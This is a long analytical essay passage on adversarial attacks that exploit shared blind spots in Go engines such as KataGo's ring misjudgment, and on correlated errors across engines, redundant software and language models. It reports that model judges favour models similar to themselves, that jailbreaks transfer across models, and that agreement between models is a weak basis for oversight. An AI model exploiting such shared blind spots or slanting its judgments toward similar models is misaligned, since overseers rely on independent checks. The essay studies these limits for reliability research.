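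The big adversary also did better against the December 2023 network than the continuous adversary had, although it had not trained on that network and had done about a quarter as much training in its final round. Pelrine found the same difference when he played by hand. He needed more than 20 attempts to beat the network at 512 visits using the continuous adversary's plan, but only three at 4,096 visits using the big adversary's plan. The first series alone would have made the network seem much harder to beat than it was.

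His eventual win with the continuous plan suggests that the trained network had learned something about rings. He threatened to cut off a tail of stones while closing in on the ring. KataGo avoided the natural connecting move, which would have lost the whole ring. But on its next move it failed to capture the stones inside, and the ring died anyway.

The nine-round experiment followed the same pattern, though a far higher share of training games, 18 per cent, were against adversaries. Each new KataGo network beat the previous adversary more than 95 per cent of the time at 256 visits. After the last round, a newly trained adversary still won 59 per cent of its games at 4,096 visits and 42 per cent at 65,536. The defence took 282 GPU-days over the nine rounds and the attack 5,114, so training against a known attack takes relatively little compute. This gives Tseng and colleagues some hope,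 and they suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might one day cover the whole class.

A network that is hard to attack may still read rings badly. Two other adversaries trained against the final network won 81 and 91 per cent of their games at 512 visits but only 4 and 5 per cent at 4,096, and more training did not help. The round-9 adversary's results at 65,536 visits rule out the explanation that the network reads rings well once it searches enough.

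The 3 and 75 per cent figures are not reliable estimates for KataGo networks from 2025 or 2026. The newest network in these matches dates from May 2024. That month KataGo began releasing larger and stronger 28-block networks, which Tseng and colleagues did not test because their modified version of the program could not yet run them. KataGo's training has changed further since then.

### One set of positions for every engine

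Testing every engine on the same set of positions with known answers would directly separate an engine's misjudgment from an attacker's failure to steer the game into positions the engine misjudges. In the closest published test, Ju and colleagues compared their own two networks on 24 games with rings. The same procedure would work for KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, MiniGo and SAI.

The answers would have to come from a source other than an engine of this family. In many ring positions, a person can count the liberties on each side to work out who captures first, and a simple program can check the count. Ju and colleagues used the owner of each point at the end of the game, which is reliable only for positions where neither player could still have changed the result.

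The set should contain safe rings as well as doomed ones. Otherwise an engine that treated every ring as dead would get full marks. Ju and colleagues took this precaution with ladders, using equal numbers that escape and that fail. Each ring should also have a twin in which one changed stone breaks the loop but leaves the winner the same. The error that belongs to the ring itself is then

$$D = v(\text{ring}) - v(\text{broken ring})$$

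which should be close to zero. For the transformer's 11×11 position at 512 visits, *D* was 79.9 − 1.7, or about 78 percentage points. Without the twin, a bad evaluation might come from something else on the board, since the adversary's games are full of moves that no normal opponent would play.

The positions should come from several sources. Using only the original adversary's games would bias the set toward KataGo's 2022 mistakes, and KataGo's later history shows that an engine can master one style of ring and fail on the next. Rings from the continuous, big and round-9 adversaries would help, as would Pelrine's games against Leela Zero and some positions built by hand. Every engine would need to receive the same recent moves, preferably in more than one order, because of what Lan and colleagues found about the last move. Each engine should be run first without search and then at several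 fixed visit counts, since the transformer's error on the small board had nearly disappeared at 2,048 visits.

With 24 independent positions, an error rate near 50 per cent would be uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way. With 400 independent positions, the uncertainty would fall to about 5 points, but positions from one adversary resemble each other, so the actual uncertainty would be larger.

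If ELF OpenGo misjudged most of the doomed rings even after a long search, its 3.5 per cent loss rate would mainly reflect the adversary's limitations. If it judged most of them correctly, the transfer would be real but narrow, and ELF OpenGo would read rings better than KataGo does. A result in between seems quite possible. The position-by-position answers would show which kinds of ring fool which engines, which is needed to calculate their joint errors.

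All this would take very little work compared with training an adversary, and it would not require access to an engine's weights. For FineArt and Golaxy, someone with ordinary access would only have to enter the positions and write down the evaluations, much as the maker of the Bilibili video did for a handful of rings.

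## What shared blind spots imply about correlated errors

Two engines make independent errors if a mistake by one leaves the other's chance of a mistake on the same position unchanged. If engine A misjudges a share $p_A$ of positions and engine B a share $p_B$, independence means that both misjudge a share $p_A p_B$. The errors are correlated if the joint share is larger than that. For two engines with the same error rate *p*, the correlation is

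$$\rho=\frac{P(\text{both err})-p^2}{p(1-p)}$$

which is 0 for independent errors and 1 if the engines always err together. An error here is a wrong answer to the question of who is winning. That question has only two answers, so engines that are both wrong also agree with each other.

Separate training does not guarantee independent errors. The same problem arises in N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system follows the majority of the outputs. If the programs failed independently, a few fairly good ones would make a very reliable system. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) shows why their failures will hardly ever be independent.

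### Why separate training does not give independent errors

Their model carries over to Go directly. Imagine all the engines that one training method could produce from different starting weights and different games. Let θ(*x*) be the share of these engines that misjudge position *x*, and draw two of them at random. For any fixed position, the two draws have nothing to do with each other, so both engines err with probability θ(*x*)². Now draw the position at random too, and average:

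$$P(\text{both err})=E[\theta(X)^2]=E[\theta(X)]^2+\mathrm{Var}(\theta(X))$$

The average error rate of a single engine is *E*[θ], so the first term is the value expected if errors were independent. The second term, the variance of θ over positions, is never negative. It is zero only if an engine is equally likely to err on every position, which is implausible for Go. Engines whose developers shared no code or games will therefore tend to fail together more often than they would if their errors were independent, because some positions are harder than others.

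Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two identical coins that land tails 40 per cent of the time under one condition and 60 per cent under another, with both conditions equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, so if the coins were independent, both would land tails in 25 per cent of joint tosses. Because they share the same condition on each toss, both land tails in 26 per cent, (0.16 + 0.36)/2.

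Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain the result as a matter of evidence. One engine's failure is a sign that the position is probably a hard one, which raises the chance that the other engine fails as well:

$$P(B \text{ errs}\mid A \text{ errs})=E[\theta]+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\theta)}{E[\theta]}$$

The result is an average over all the pairs of engines that the method could produce, so two particular engines might by chance err on entirely different positions.

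Even mild variation in difficulty between inputs can greatly increase the number of programs needed for a reliable majority vote. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000 on average, and no input defeats more than a tenth of the programs. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would fail less than once in a billion inputs. With the variation included, achieving that failure rate takes seventeen programs.

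The model assumes that the two draws are separate, which suits KataGo and ELF OpenGo better than it suits Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. If one engine learned from the other's games, their errors on a fixed position are no longer independent, and the formula gains a third term:

$$P(\text{both err})=E[\theta]^2+\mathrm{Var}(\theta)+E[c(X)]$$

Here *c*(*x*) is the part of the covariance between the two engines' errors on position *x* that comes from the exchange. If two engines both misread rings, we cannot tell from that alone how much of the overlap comes from difficulty and how much from borrowing.

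### A worked example

Suppose that one position in 1,000 is hard, and that each of two engines errs on 90 per cent of hard positions and 0.1 per cent of the rest. I chose these numbers for illustration; nobody has measured them. Each engine then errs on 0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.001 of all positions, or 0.19 per cent. If their errors were independent, both would err on the square of this, or 3.6 per million positions. The true joint rate is 0.001 × 0.9² + 0.999 × 0.001², or about 811 per million, which is 225 times as high. The correlation between the two engines' errors is 0.43.

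More engines help surprisingly little. The table gives errors per million positions.

| Engines | All err, if errors were independent | All err, in the example | Majority errs, in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,899 | 1,899 | 1,899 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 811 | – |
| 3 | 0.007 | 729 | 975 |
| 4 | 0.000013 | 656 | – |
| 5 | 0.000000025 | 590 | 991 |

In the example, adding a fifth engine removes only a tenth of the unanimous errors, because nearly all of them occur on hard positions, where the fifth engine also errs nine times in ten. If the engines erred independently, adding it would make unanimous errors more than 500 times rarer.

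A majority vote does worse with five engines than with three. Three are enough to remove almost all the errors on ordinary positions. On a hard position most engines are wrong, so a larger panel is more likely to return the wrong answer. As the panel grows, the overall error rate climbs towards 1,000 per million, the share of positions that are hard. Eckhardt and Lee prove that adding voters makes the majority less reliable wherever θ, the probability that an engine is wrong, is above one half.

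In this model, 43 per cent of randomly sampled positions that fool engine A also fool engine B, although B errs on only 0.19 per cent of positions overall. About 90 per cent of the positions that fool both engines also fool a third.

### When an opponent chooses the positions

Every figure so far depends on where the positions come from. Eckhardt and Lee call this the usage distribution, meaning how often each input turns up when the system is in use. An opponent who knows about the hard positions can change this distribution.

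| Share of hard positions | One engine errs | Both err | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.19% | 0.08% | 0.43 |
| 50% | 45% | 41% | 0.82 |
| 100% | 90% | 81% | 0 |

In the last row, every position is hard, so θ no longer varies and the errors are independent by definition. Yet each engine is wrong on 90 per cent of positions, all five are wrong on 59 per cent, and their majority is wrong on 99 per cent. A low correlation is therefore reassuring only if the error rate on the same positions is also low, and a correlation measured on ordinary games can't be carried over to games against an attacker.

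The adversary's win rates against ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero are not estimates of how often both engines misjudge the same position. The engines play the adversary in separate games and so meet different positions, and the win rates also depend on how well the adversary steers the game.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes the best-known test of independence. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The experimenters gave every student the same specification, revised after an earlier trial exposed ambiguities, and told them not to discuss the project with each other.

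Each program had to pass 200 random test cases before it counted as finished. Every program got a different set, because a common set might have filtered out the faults the programs shared. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

Six of the programs Knight and Leveson tested never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of inputs. But 1,255 inputs caused more than one program to fail, and two of those caused eight to fail. If the programs had failed independently, each at its own rate, about 126 inputs would have caused more than one failure. The test statistic was 100.5, well above the 2.33 needed to reject independence with 99 per cent confidence.

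Programs written by students at different universities still failed on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 323 of the million inputs, and a particular Irvine program failed on all 323 of them, although it failed on only 936 inputs in total. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one.

About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. For example, four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the program's limited precision made the cosine comparison give wrong answers in borderline cases. This caused at most 206 failures per million inputs in any program, so 200 acceptance tests had only about a 4 per cent chance of exposing it. At least two other students made a mistake when checking whether three points lay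 on a straight line. The angle between such points can be either 0 or 180 degrees, but these students checked for only one of the two.

Students at two universities separately arrived at rules that are nearly always right, similar to the liberty-counting shortcut that Wu suspects Go networks use.

The experiment was limited to one task, short programs, and mostly inexperienced programmers. Some proponents of N-version programming attacked it, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misstating the experiment's methods and claims. The original paper rejects independence only for this task and does not conclude that redundancy is useless.

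According to Littlewood and colleagues, systems that took a majority vote among three of these programs were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. If the programs had failed independently, the systems would have been more than 600 times as reliable, based on the failure rates that Knight and Leveson list. Some three-program systems were less reliable than some single programs, so the average is a poor guide to any particular system.

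### Engines built by different methods

In a later analysis, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in the way teams develop software would not do much to prevent correlated failures. Larger differences might. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that come from different methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty. If θ*A*(*x*) is the share of engines built by method A that misjudge *x*, and θ*B*(*x*) the share for method B, then

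$$P(\text{both err})=E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B]+\mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B)$$

The variance term is now a covariance, which can be small or even negative. If positions that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the engines fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

If each method in the worked example has its own set of hard positions, still one in 1,000, the number of shared errors depends on how much the two sets overlap. If the sets are identical, the engines err together on 811 positions per million, as before. If half of each set is common to both, they err together on 407 per million. With no overlap, the number falls to 2.8, slightly below the 3.6 expected if their errors were independent.

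A second method can be useful even if it is much worse. Suppose engine B errs on 5 per cent of all positions, regardless of difficulty. It makes 26 times as many mistakes as A, but the two err together on only 95 positions per million, far fewer than two copies of the better method do. However, A and B disagree on about one position in twenty, and someone has to find out which engine is right.

Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming negative covariance in a real application. They also warn that if the second method is unreliable enough, a pair built by different methods can do worse than two programs built by the better one. With majority voting among three programs, mixing methods can make the system less reliable even if the methods are equally reliable on average. They think mixing will probably help somewhat in a system that fails only if both programs fail, since two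 methods will rarely have exactly the same pattern of difficulty.

The ring problem persisted in Go engines with a new server, new starting weights, a new implementation of the AlphaZero papers, or a transformer in place of the convolutional network. On ring positions, these engines all seem to use the same method. A person who counts liberties, or a simple program that does so, uses a different method. Such a program would judge most of the board very badly, but its errors about which side wins a race around a ring should have little in common with those of a network trained on games.

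### Correlated errors in language models

Nobody has published a table of Go engines' errors on thousands of ordinary positions, but such tables exist for language models, which researchers routinely test on long lists of questions with known answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used two such tables in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, covering 349 models on the HuggingFace leaderboard and 71 on Stanford's HELM. For each pair of models, they counted how often the wrong answers matched on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong.

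On Helm, when two models both answered wrongly, their answers matched 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent for random choices among the wrong options. On HuggingFace, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company or with the same base architecture matched more often, but on HuggingFace each factor added only about 7 percentage points. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. One pair, from Google and Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

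The random baseline makes the finding look a little stronger than it is. Writers of multiple-choice tests try to include a tempting wrong option, and two models with nothing in common could both choose it. The measure also covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it leaves out how often they err together, which is the quantity in Eckhardt and Lee's formula.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure that covers both. It compares the agreement between two models with the agreement to be expected from their accuracy alone:

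$$\kappa_p=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

The observed agreement, $c_{\text{obs}}$, is the chance that the models give the same answer when each samples from its own output probabilities. The expected agreement, $c_{\text{exp}}$, is the same chance for two equally accurate models whose errors fall on questions at random. When two engines each give a definite answer to a yes-or-no question, the measure equals the correlation, which is 0.43 in the worked example.

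Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models by accuracy and compared each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. This is unfortunate because people will want to use the most capable models to check each other.

The baseline assumes that every question is equally hard, so by Eckhardt and Lee's argument, ordinary variation in difficulty is enough to push the score above zero. A positive score therefore does not by itself show that the models learned the same mistakes from similar training. Goel and colleagues found similarity only slightly higher on harder questions, which they take as evidence that difficulty does not explain why similarity rises with capability. That finding is less relevant to why the scores are positive at all. They also report that a different architecture, Mamba, may not be enough to make errors more diverse, which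 fits the transformer experiment in Go.

Both papers also tested language models as judges, which can overlook shared mistakes just as KataGo can when used as an examiner. Kim and colleagues found that model judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. In Goel and colleagues' tests, all nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after accounting for accuracy.

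Work from 2026 often expresses correlation as an effective number of independent votes. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives the standard formula for *N* voters with an average correlation ρ:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten model judges, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The dependence was stronger among the most accurate judges, including those from different providers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine is equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. For numerical estimates by small models, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between different models, at which 30 models would be equivalent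 to 1.65 independent ones. Models from the same family were not detectably more correlated than others.

The effective number can be misleading if the errors are concentrated in a few hard cases. By this formula, the five engines in the worked example are worth 1.8 votes, which suggests a modest benefit over one engine. But on hard positions, their majority is wrong more often than a single engine.

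The highest correlation comes from forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier work. I would be cautious about this comparison because the human figures come from different questions. Some of the correlation also comes from the events themselves, since every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when something unlikely happens.

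*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. On 98.4 per cent of questions, at least one model was right. The paper attributes the vote's poor result to correlated errors. That is probably part of the reason, but a vote that includes many weaker models can also score below the best one without any unusual correlation.

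A second model can still be useful despite these results. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) argues that a group with lower average accuracy can beat a group of the best models if its members come from different families, which is Littlewood and Miller's point in another setting. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) likewise finds agreement between models useful for choosing answers. It distinguishes how often models err on the same question from how often they then give the same wrong answer. When the question is who is winning a Go game, the second rate is always 100 per cent because there is only one wrong answer.

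In public competitions in 2025 and 2026, people tried to make language models break their rules. Attacks that worked on one model often worked on others, though not equally well. Like the ring attack, these results show that models share weaknesses that a determined person can find. They do not measure how often models err on the same questions from ordinary users.

### What the Go evidence supports

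The evidence supports a shared class of errors among Go engines. Several separately trained engines misjudge large, endangered rings, so θ must be well above its usual level on at least some of these positions. By Eckhardt and Lee's formula, errors are then unlikely to be independent on any pool of positions that includes such rings. No one has measured how large the correlation is over ordinary positions.

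The correlation between the engines' errors depends on their other mistakes as well as their shared blind spot. In the worked example, if the hard positions stay the same but each engine independently errs on 5 per cent of ordinary positions instead of 0.1 per cent, the correlation drops from 0.43 to 0.015. The engines still fail on the hard positions as often as before, but those failures are now only a small part of their errors.

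The correlation also depends on how often rings occur. Wu estimates that fewer than one game in 1,000 contains a large endangered ring, so a rate of one hard position in 1,000 is too high if rings are the only hard positions. With a rate of one in 10,000 and the original error rates, the correlation is 0.07. Assuming independence would still be a mistake, because the engines would err together 69 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Ladders, difficult openings and undiscovered blind spots would raise the correlation again, by an unknown amount.

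The ring results are also a poor guide to how often engines share errors, because the search started from KataGo's mistakes and kept the one that an attacker could exploit most reliably. Even testing every engine on the same set of rings would leave out games without rings.

To measure the correlation itself, someone would have to draw positions at random from ordinary games, establish who is really winning, and record each engine's answer. The sample would have to be large, because at the joint error rate of the worked example, two given engines would both err on only about 81 of 100,000 positions. Finding the correct answers would be harder, since they could not come from an engine of the same family. A program can solve late endgames by exhaustive search, but a correlation measured there might not hold for the middle of the game, where the rings form.

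## Whether agreement between engines can certify a judgment

People use Go engines without knowing how strongly the engines' errors are correlated. Suppose a player asks KataGo and ELF OpenGo who is winning a middle-game position too complicated for any human to read, and both engines favour White. Their agreement certifies the judgment if it gives sufficient grounds for accepting it without checking it by other means. The argument that it does has three premises:

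1. Each engine is usually right.
2. The engines' errors are nearly independent, so they are seldom wrong about the same position.
3. The position resembles those on which people have tested the engines.

If all of this is true, a verdict the engines agree on is almost certainly correct. In the worked example, each engine misjudges 0.19 per cent of positions. If their errors were independent, an agreed verdict would be wrong only about 0.0004 per cent of the time.

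### Testing the premises

Match results are good but indirect evidence that each engine is usually right. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, point out that people can easily see whether a chess engine wins its games but cannot judge its individual decisions. An engine could win nearly every game and still misjudge almost every position of some rare kind. KataGo's record against the ring attack shows that this can happen without any warning from the engine's reported confidence.

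Rings also show that engines' errors are not independent in general. In Wu's informal test, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo all misjudged rings that KataGo misjudges too. Errors may well be nearly independent on ordinary positions, but using agreement to certify a judgment then depends on knowing that the position is ordinary.

This premise is the hardest to check, because nobody can tell whether a position resembles a blind spot that hasn't been discovered. Rings are easy to see, so a player who has heard of the attack can distrust the engines whenever a large one appears. But people had been using KataGo to play against and to analyze games since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of no one who exploited the weakness before they did. The gift attack was discovered even later, and its positions have no feature as obvious as a ring.

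Looking inside the network doesn't remove this difficulty. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's internal activity on a board containing a ring with its activity on the same board after one stone was changed to break the ring. The two were fairly similar at layer 25, but a few channels differed sharply at layer 26. A program might be able to warn of rings by monitoring those channels. But the researchers knew which two boards to compare because an attack had already exposed the weakness.

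The premise also fails whenever an opponent who knows about a blind spot chooses the position.

### What agreement adds in the example

The value of a second engine's agreement depends on how much likelier it is when the first engine is right than when it is wrong. On a question with two answers, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(A\text{ right}\mid\text{agree})}{P(A\text{ wrong}\mid\text{agree})}=\frac{P(A\text{ right})}{P(A\text{ wrong})}\times\frac{P(B\text{ right}\mid A\text{ right})}{P(B\text{ wrong}\mid A\text{ wrong})}$$

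Without B, the odds that A is right are about 526 to 1. If the two engines' errors were independent, B's agreement would multiply these odds by about 526. But in the example B errs on 43 per cent of the positions that A misjudges, so its agreement multiplies the odds by only 2.3 and lowers the error rate from 0.19 to 0.08 per cent.

On hard positions, agreement between engines A and B makes a verdict less credible. Each engine is right only one time in ten there, and B is nine times as likely to agree with A when A is wrong as when A is right. Agreement therefore lowers the odds that A is right from 1:9 to 1:81, so an agreed verdict is wrong about 99 per cent of the time.

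A player who cannot tell hard positions from ordinary ones has to rely on an average, which depends on how common the hard positions are.

| Share of hard positions | One engine is wrong | The engines disagree | An agreed verdict is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.19% | 0.22% | 0.08% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 0.38% | 0.81% |
| 10% | 9.1% | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| 50% | 45.0% | 9.1% | 44.6% |
| 100% | 90% | 18% | 99% |

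Agreement removes more than half of the error when one position in 1,000 is hard, but less than a fifth when one in 100 is. The 0.08 per cent figure is therefore useless to someone who does not know where a position came from. Testing the engines on additional ordinary games would not help much, because those games would contain the usual small share of hard positions.

### Why disagreement proves more than agreement

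White's bonus normally includes half a point, so one player must win. If two engines disagree about who wins with best play, one of them is wrong. Agreement doesn't show that they are right, because both could be wrong.

Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, give an equation that makes the difference exact. Let $e_A$ and $e_B$ be the engines' error rates, $e_{AB}$ the rate at which both err, and *d* the rate at which they disagree. Adding the two error rates counts every joint error twice, and joint errors cause no disagreement, so

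$$d=e_A+e_B-2e_{AB},\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \frac{e_A+e_B}{2}=\frac d2+e_{AB}$$

The engines' average error rate is half their disagreement rate plus their joint error rate, so it is at least half the disagreement rate. In the example, the engines disagree on 0.22 per cent of positions, so their average error rate is at least 0.11 per cent. The true average is 0.19 per cent, and the other 0.08 percentage points are joint errors.

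The same equation gives no useful upper limit, because the disagreement rate does not limit how often both engines are wrong. Two engines that never disagree could both be perfect or both be wrong every time. On hard positions, the engines disagree 18 per cent of the time, so the guaranteed minimum error rate is 9 per cent, a tenth of the true rate.

Disagreement between two engines proves that at least one is wrong only if their outputs estimate the same quantity. An engine's value output is based on the results of its own games, so 55 per cent for White is roughly a forecast of how often White would win if that engine played both sides. Another engine's output of 45 per cent for the same position may be just as accurate for its own games. Both engines must also use the same rules and the same komi (White's bonus points). A large gap, such as 95 per cent against 5, is much stronger evidence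 of a mistake, but still not strict proof.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Some methods estimate error rates without known correct answers, but they need additional assumptions. Rings are an example of what happens when those assumptions fail.

Platanios and colleagues start with three classifiers, programs that each answer the same yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, the agreement rate $a_{ij}$ between classifiers *i* and *j* satisfies $2a_{ij}-1=(1-2e_i)(1-2e_j)$. Three classifiers form three pairs, so there are three equations for three unknown error rates. If every classifier does better than chance, the solution for the first is

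$$e_1=\frac12\left(1-\sqrt{\frac{(2a_{12}-1)(2a_{13}-1)}{2a_{23}-1}}\right)$$

The formula gives an error rate of 1,089 per million for three engines from the worked example, but the true rate is 1,899. It misses nearly all the joint errors because it treats the agreement they produce as evidence of accuracy.

The method does much worse on hard positions alone. The errors there are independent, as the method requires, but each engine is wrong 90 per cent of the time. Every pair therefore agrees on 82 per cent of positions, the same rate as if each engine were wrong only 10 per cent of the time. Both error rates satisfy the equations, and the assumption that engines do better than chance leads to the wrong one, 10 per cent.

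Platanios and colleagues know that independence is unrealistic, so they also give a method for dependent errors. They treat every joint error rate as another unknown, which leaves fewer equations than unknowns, and choose the solution with the least dependence. They tested this on NELL, a system that learns from web pages whether a phrase names a city, a river or something else. With about 20,000 labelled examples in each of 15 categories, their estimates of four classifiers' error rates were off by an average of 0.49 percentage points. When they assumed independence and used three of the classifiers, the estimates were off by an average of 2.82 points.

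The classifiers in that test each used different evidence, such as the spelling of a phrase or the verbs that appear with it, but their joint error rates still averaged roughly nine times what independence would predict. In the Go example, the ratio is 225. Go engines also evaluate the same board, so there is less reason to prefer the solution with the least dependence.

For three engines from the example, the improved method gives the same wrong answer as the simple one, because an independent solution fits all their agreement rates. A panel of five would reveal some dependence, since its votes would split three to two more often than independent errors allow. But no number of engines would reveal which side of a split is right, because hard positions on which each engine is wrong 90 per cent of the time produce the same splits as positions on which each is right 90 per cent of the time.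 Each engine's overall error rate would be 1,899 per million in the first case and 1,099 in the second. Both are far better than chance, so assuming that the engines do better than chance cannot settle which case holds.

Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that pairs of image classifiers disagreed on new pictures about as often as they were wrong. The networks in each pair had the same design and were trained on the same pictures, differing only in random details such as their starting weights. Their disagreement rate could have been anywhere from zero to twice their error rate. In one set of runs with different starting weights, the networks were wrong on 33.7 per cent of pictures and disagreed on 30.7 per cent.

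"Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement" proves that the rate at which two networks disagree equals the rate at which one network is wrong, on average over training runs, if the collection of networks is calibrated. For Go, consider a group of positions in each of which a share *q* of engines favours White. Calibration would mean that White is winning in a share *q* of those positions. Two engines drawn at random then disagree with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). One engine drawn at random wrongly favours White with probability *q*(1 − *q*) and wrongly favours Black with probability (1 − *q*)*q*, so its total probability of error is also 2*q*(1 − *q*).

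The engines in the example are far from calibrated on hard positions. Nine in ten favour the losing side, so two engines disagree 18 per cent of the time, but each is wrong 90 per cent of the time. Over all positions, however, the disagreement rate of 0.22 per cent is close to the error rate of 0.19 per cent, because disagreement on ordinary positions is about twice the error rate, which happens to offset the shortfall on hard ones. Someone who checked only the totals would conclude that the method worked.

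Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that checking calibration requires the correct answers, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary. They think it may be safe to assume calibration on data like the training data. When they tested networks on a different kind of picture, such as sketches after training on photographs, the relationship held for many combinations but not all.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, call the method circular for this reason. They show that the average disagreement rate is the error rate the networks collectively predict for themselves, so trusting it means trusting their combined confidence. They also find that calibration gets worse on inputs where the networks disagree more, even when the data resemble the training data. Rings are a different and more troublesome failure because the engines agree on them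 and are badly wrong.

### What a passed consistency check shows

Comparing two engines is a consistency check. Fluri and colleagues define such a check by a rule that the correct answers to several related questions must satisfy, even when nobody knows those answers. If a program's answers break the rule, at least one of them is wrong. For example, a chess position and its mirror image, with the colours swapped, must be equally good for the player to move.

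Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess engine, at 400 search steps per position. It scores positions from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns cannot change the outcome, but it changed the score by more than 0.5 in 0.09 per cent of 200,000 random positions. In one position, the estimated chance of winning changed by 69 percentage points. Playing the only legal move cannot change the outcome either, but it sometimes caused similar jumps. They also found failures in Stockfish, a chess engine that searches by a different method.

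Eight times as much search made the failures only 3 to 6.6 times rarer. Even with the engine at 1,600 search steps, a program that looked for inconsistent positions found up to nine times as many as random sampling. Failure rates on random positions can therefore be a poor guide to what a determined opponent will find, as can engines' joint error rates.

Fluri and colleagues warn that an engine may pass every check and still be wrong. For example, a rotated ring is still a ring, so an engine that misreads it in every orientation passes the rotation test. KataGo averages its policy over rotated and reflected copies of the board before it searches, which reduces differences between orientations but cannot correct a mistake common to all of them.

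Another of their rules is that a position's evaluation should barely change after the engine plays the move it considers best. KataGo can pass this test on the move that loses the game, because its estimated chance of winning is above 99 per cent both before and after the mistake. The inconsistency appears only when the estimate collapses. An analyst reviewing the game could prove that some earlier estimate was wrong, but only after the ring had been lost.

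Comparing a position that contains a ring with a matching position in which the ring is broken would expose the error directly. But someone would first have to establish that both positions have the same winner, which requires the independent judgment that agreement between engines was meant to replace.

### Where agreement is useful

Agreement between engines is still useful. In the example, out of every million positions, each engine misjudges 999 ordinary ones, but both misjudge the same ordinary position only about once. Nearly all the errors that the comparison misses come from the shared blind spot. A second engine is therefore very good at catching the first engine's individual mistakes, including any due to an unlucky training run or a damaged network file. For a player reviewing an ordinary game, agreement between KataGo and ELF OpenGo is good evidence, and there is little reason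 to seek more.

Checking disagreements is also an efficient way to find errors. In the example, the engines disagree on about one position in 460, and A is wrong in half of these cases. Finding one of A's errors would take two checks on average among the disagreements, compared with 527 among positions chosen at random.

Disagreement between the engines reveals 99.9 per cent of A's errors on ordinary positions but only 10 per cent of its errors on hard ones. Still, disagreements become about forty times as common when the share of hard positions rises from 0.1 to 50 per cent. A server that runs two engines on every game might notice this increase across many games and suspect that someone had found a weakness, but a player analysing one position could not.

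Agreement between engines can be a sensible basis for choosing a move in a friendly game or for deciding which positions to examine more closely. But it cannot justify skipping that examination when an error would be serious or when an opponent helped choose the position.

### Proofs of life and exact solutions

Some judgments in Go can be proved, and a proof does not depend on whether the position resembles earlier ones. In 1976 Benson published an algorithm that identifies groups no opponent can capture, even if their owner passes on every turn. According to Wang and colleagues, KataGo's code uses this algorithm.

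For Black's groups, the algorithm first lists every region that Black's stones enclose, whether the points inside are empty or hold white stones. A region is vital to a group if every empty point in it is a liberty of that group. The program then works by elimination:

1. Discard any group with fewer than two vital regions.
2. Discard any region that borders a discarded group.
3. Repeat until nothing changes.

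The groups that remain are unconditionally alive. To capture one, White would have to fill its vital regions. But the last white stone in a region would have no liberties and would capture nothing, because the group still has liberties in another region. The algorithm uses no search or estimates, so it can treat a ring like any other shape. It could never have certified the rings that KataGo lost, because the adversary captured them.

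The algorithm can seldom provide this certainty in the middle of a game, because most healthy groups at that stage would die if their owner never answered a threat. If two engines rate a ring as safe and the algorithm does not confirm it, the player learns only that the ring may need defending.

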